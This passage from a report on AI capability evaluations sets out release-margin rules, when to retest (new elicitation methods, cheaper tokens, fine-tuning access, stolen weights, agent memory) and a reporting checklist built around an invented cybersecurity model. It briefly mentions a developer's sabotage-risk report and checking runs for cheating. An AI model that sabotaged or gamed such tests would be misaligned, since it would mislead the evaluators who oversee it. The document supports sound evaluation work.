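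The decision for the invented model doesn't depend on extreme assumptions about costs. If all scores from 58% to 69% were equally likely, the probability of reaching 60% would be 82%. Allowing for errors in the forecast would lower that probability, but probably not to 5%.

The developer can also reduce *F* by making its first response less drastic. OpenAI paused only the activities with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. In February 2026, Anthropic found it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed one of its thresholds for automated AI research. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway. Steps like these let a developer use a wide margin for adding monitoring, safeguards and further tests, and a narrower one for stopping a release.

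This graduated approach works less well for open weights. A developer can't recall them after a miss, so *M* is higher and the developer should require a lower *p* before release. To avoid a long delay, the developer could offer the model through an API first and publish the weights once the tests are complete.

### When to test again

A decision based on *p* goes out of date when something changes what attackers can do. Five kinds of change should prompt a new test, or at least a new calculation.

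- **A new elicitation method.** The evaluator should retest if an outside group publishes a method that clearly beats the evaluator's best one at equal cost on related harmless tasks. A quick first check is to try it on the tasks that the model narrowly failed.
- **Cheaper tokens.** In the example, a 37% fall in price is enough to bring the forecast to 60% for an attacker with $1,200 per run. The evaluator may only need to read the existing curve at a larger budget. Liu's notes make the related point that expensive capabilities may become cheap later, so tests at high budgets give early warning.
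- **Opened fine-tuning access.** If the developer lets customers train a model that was previously closed to them, the 5 points from weight updates become available to ordinary users, and the top of their range rises from 64% to 69%.
- **Released or stolen weights.** The developer should finish testing before it publishes weights, with refusals removed and domain training included. After a theft, it should recalculate the risk for an attacker who has full access and no monitoring.
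- **Lasting memory.** A product that keeps an agent's notes between sessions lets lessons from one attempt help with the next. A test that starts with an empty memory will miss this, so the evaluator should let the agent build up notes on development tasks first.

Developers also need a fixed date for the next test, because these changes may go unnoticed. Six months, the interval in Anthropic's old policy and Microsoft's framework, seems a sensible maximum when methods are improving this quickly. In the invented example, six months is too long, because falling prices alone could bring the forecast to the threshold in four months.

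### A reporting checklist

To judge a safety decision, readers need to see the budget, methods and assumptions behind it. This checklist covers the main ones, with entries for the invented model.

| What to report | Entry for the invented model |
|---|---|
| Model tested | Exact version and date, with refusals removed |
| Attacker | A criminal group with API access and $1,200 per run; a second case with stolen weights |
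| Retries and verifier | The target allows retries and shows whether an attack worked |
| Tasks and threshold | 100 cybersecurity tasks; 60%, with the reasons for that figure |
| Tested budget | 10 million tokens per run, including cached tokens; at most $12 |
| Runs | Five per task, each scored separately |
| Score and slope | 38%; 10 points per tenfold increase, based on 15 late successes |
| Feedback loops | 6 points more than plain attempts at equal total cost |
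| Weight updates | 5 points more than a frozen model at equal total cost |
| Other methods tried | All of them, including failures, with the cost of each |
| Check on the methods | No test with a planted skill, so failures are weaker evidence |
| Leakage and cheating | Logs searched for answers; successful runs checked separately |
| Forecast | 58% at a billion tokens; range 38–71% |
| Overlap between gains | Not measured; 58–69% if the forecast is right |
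| Margin rule | Act unless the evaluator can rule out a score of 60% |
| Decision | Treat the threshold as crossed; add safeguards before release |
| What would reverse it | Runs at a billion tokens, with all methods combined, whose upper error limit is below 60% |
| Next test | Within four months, or sooner if any of the five changes occurs |
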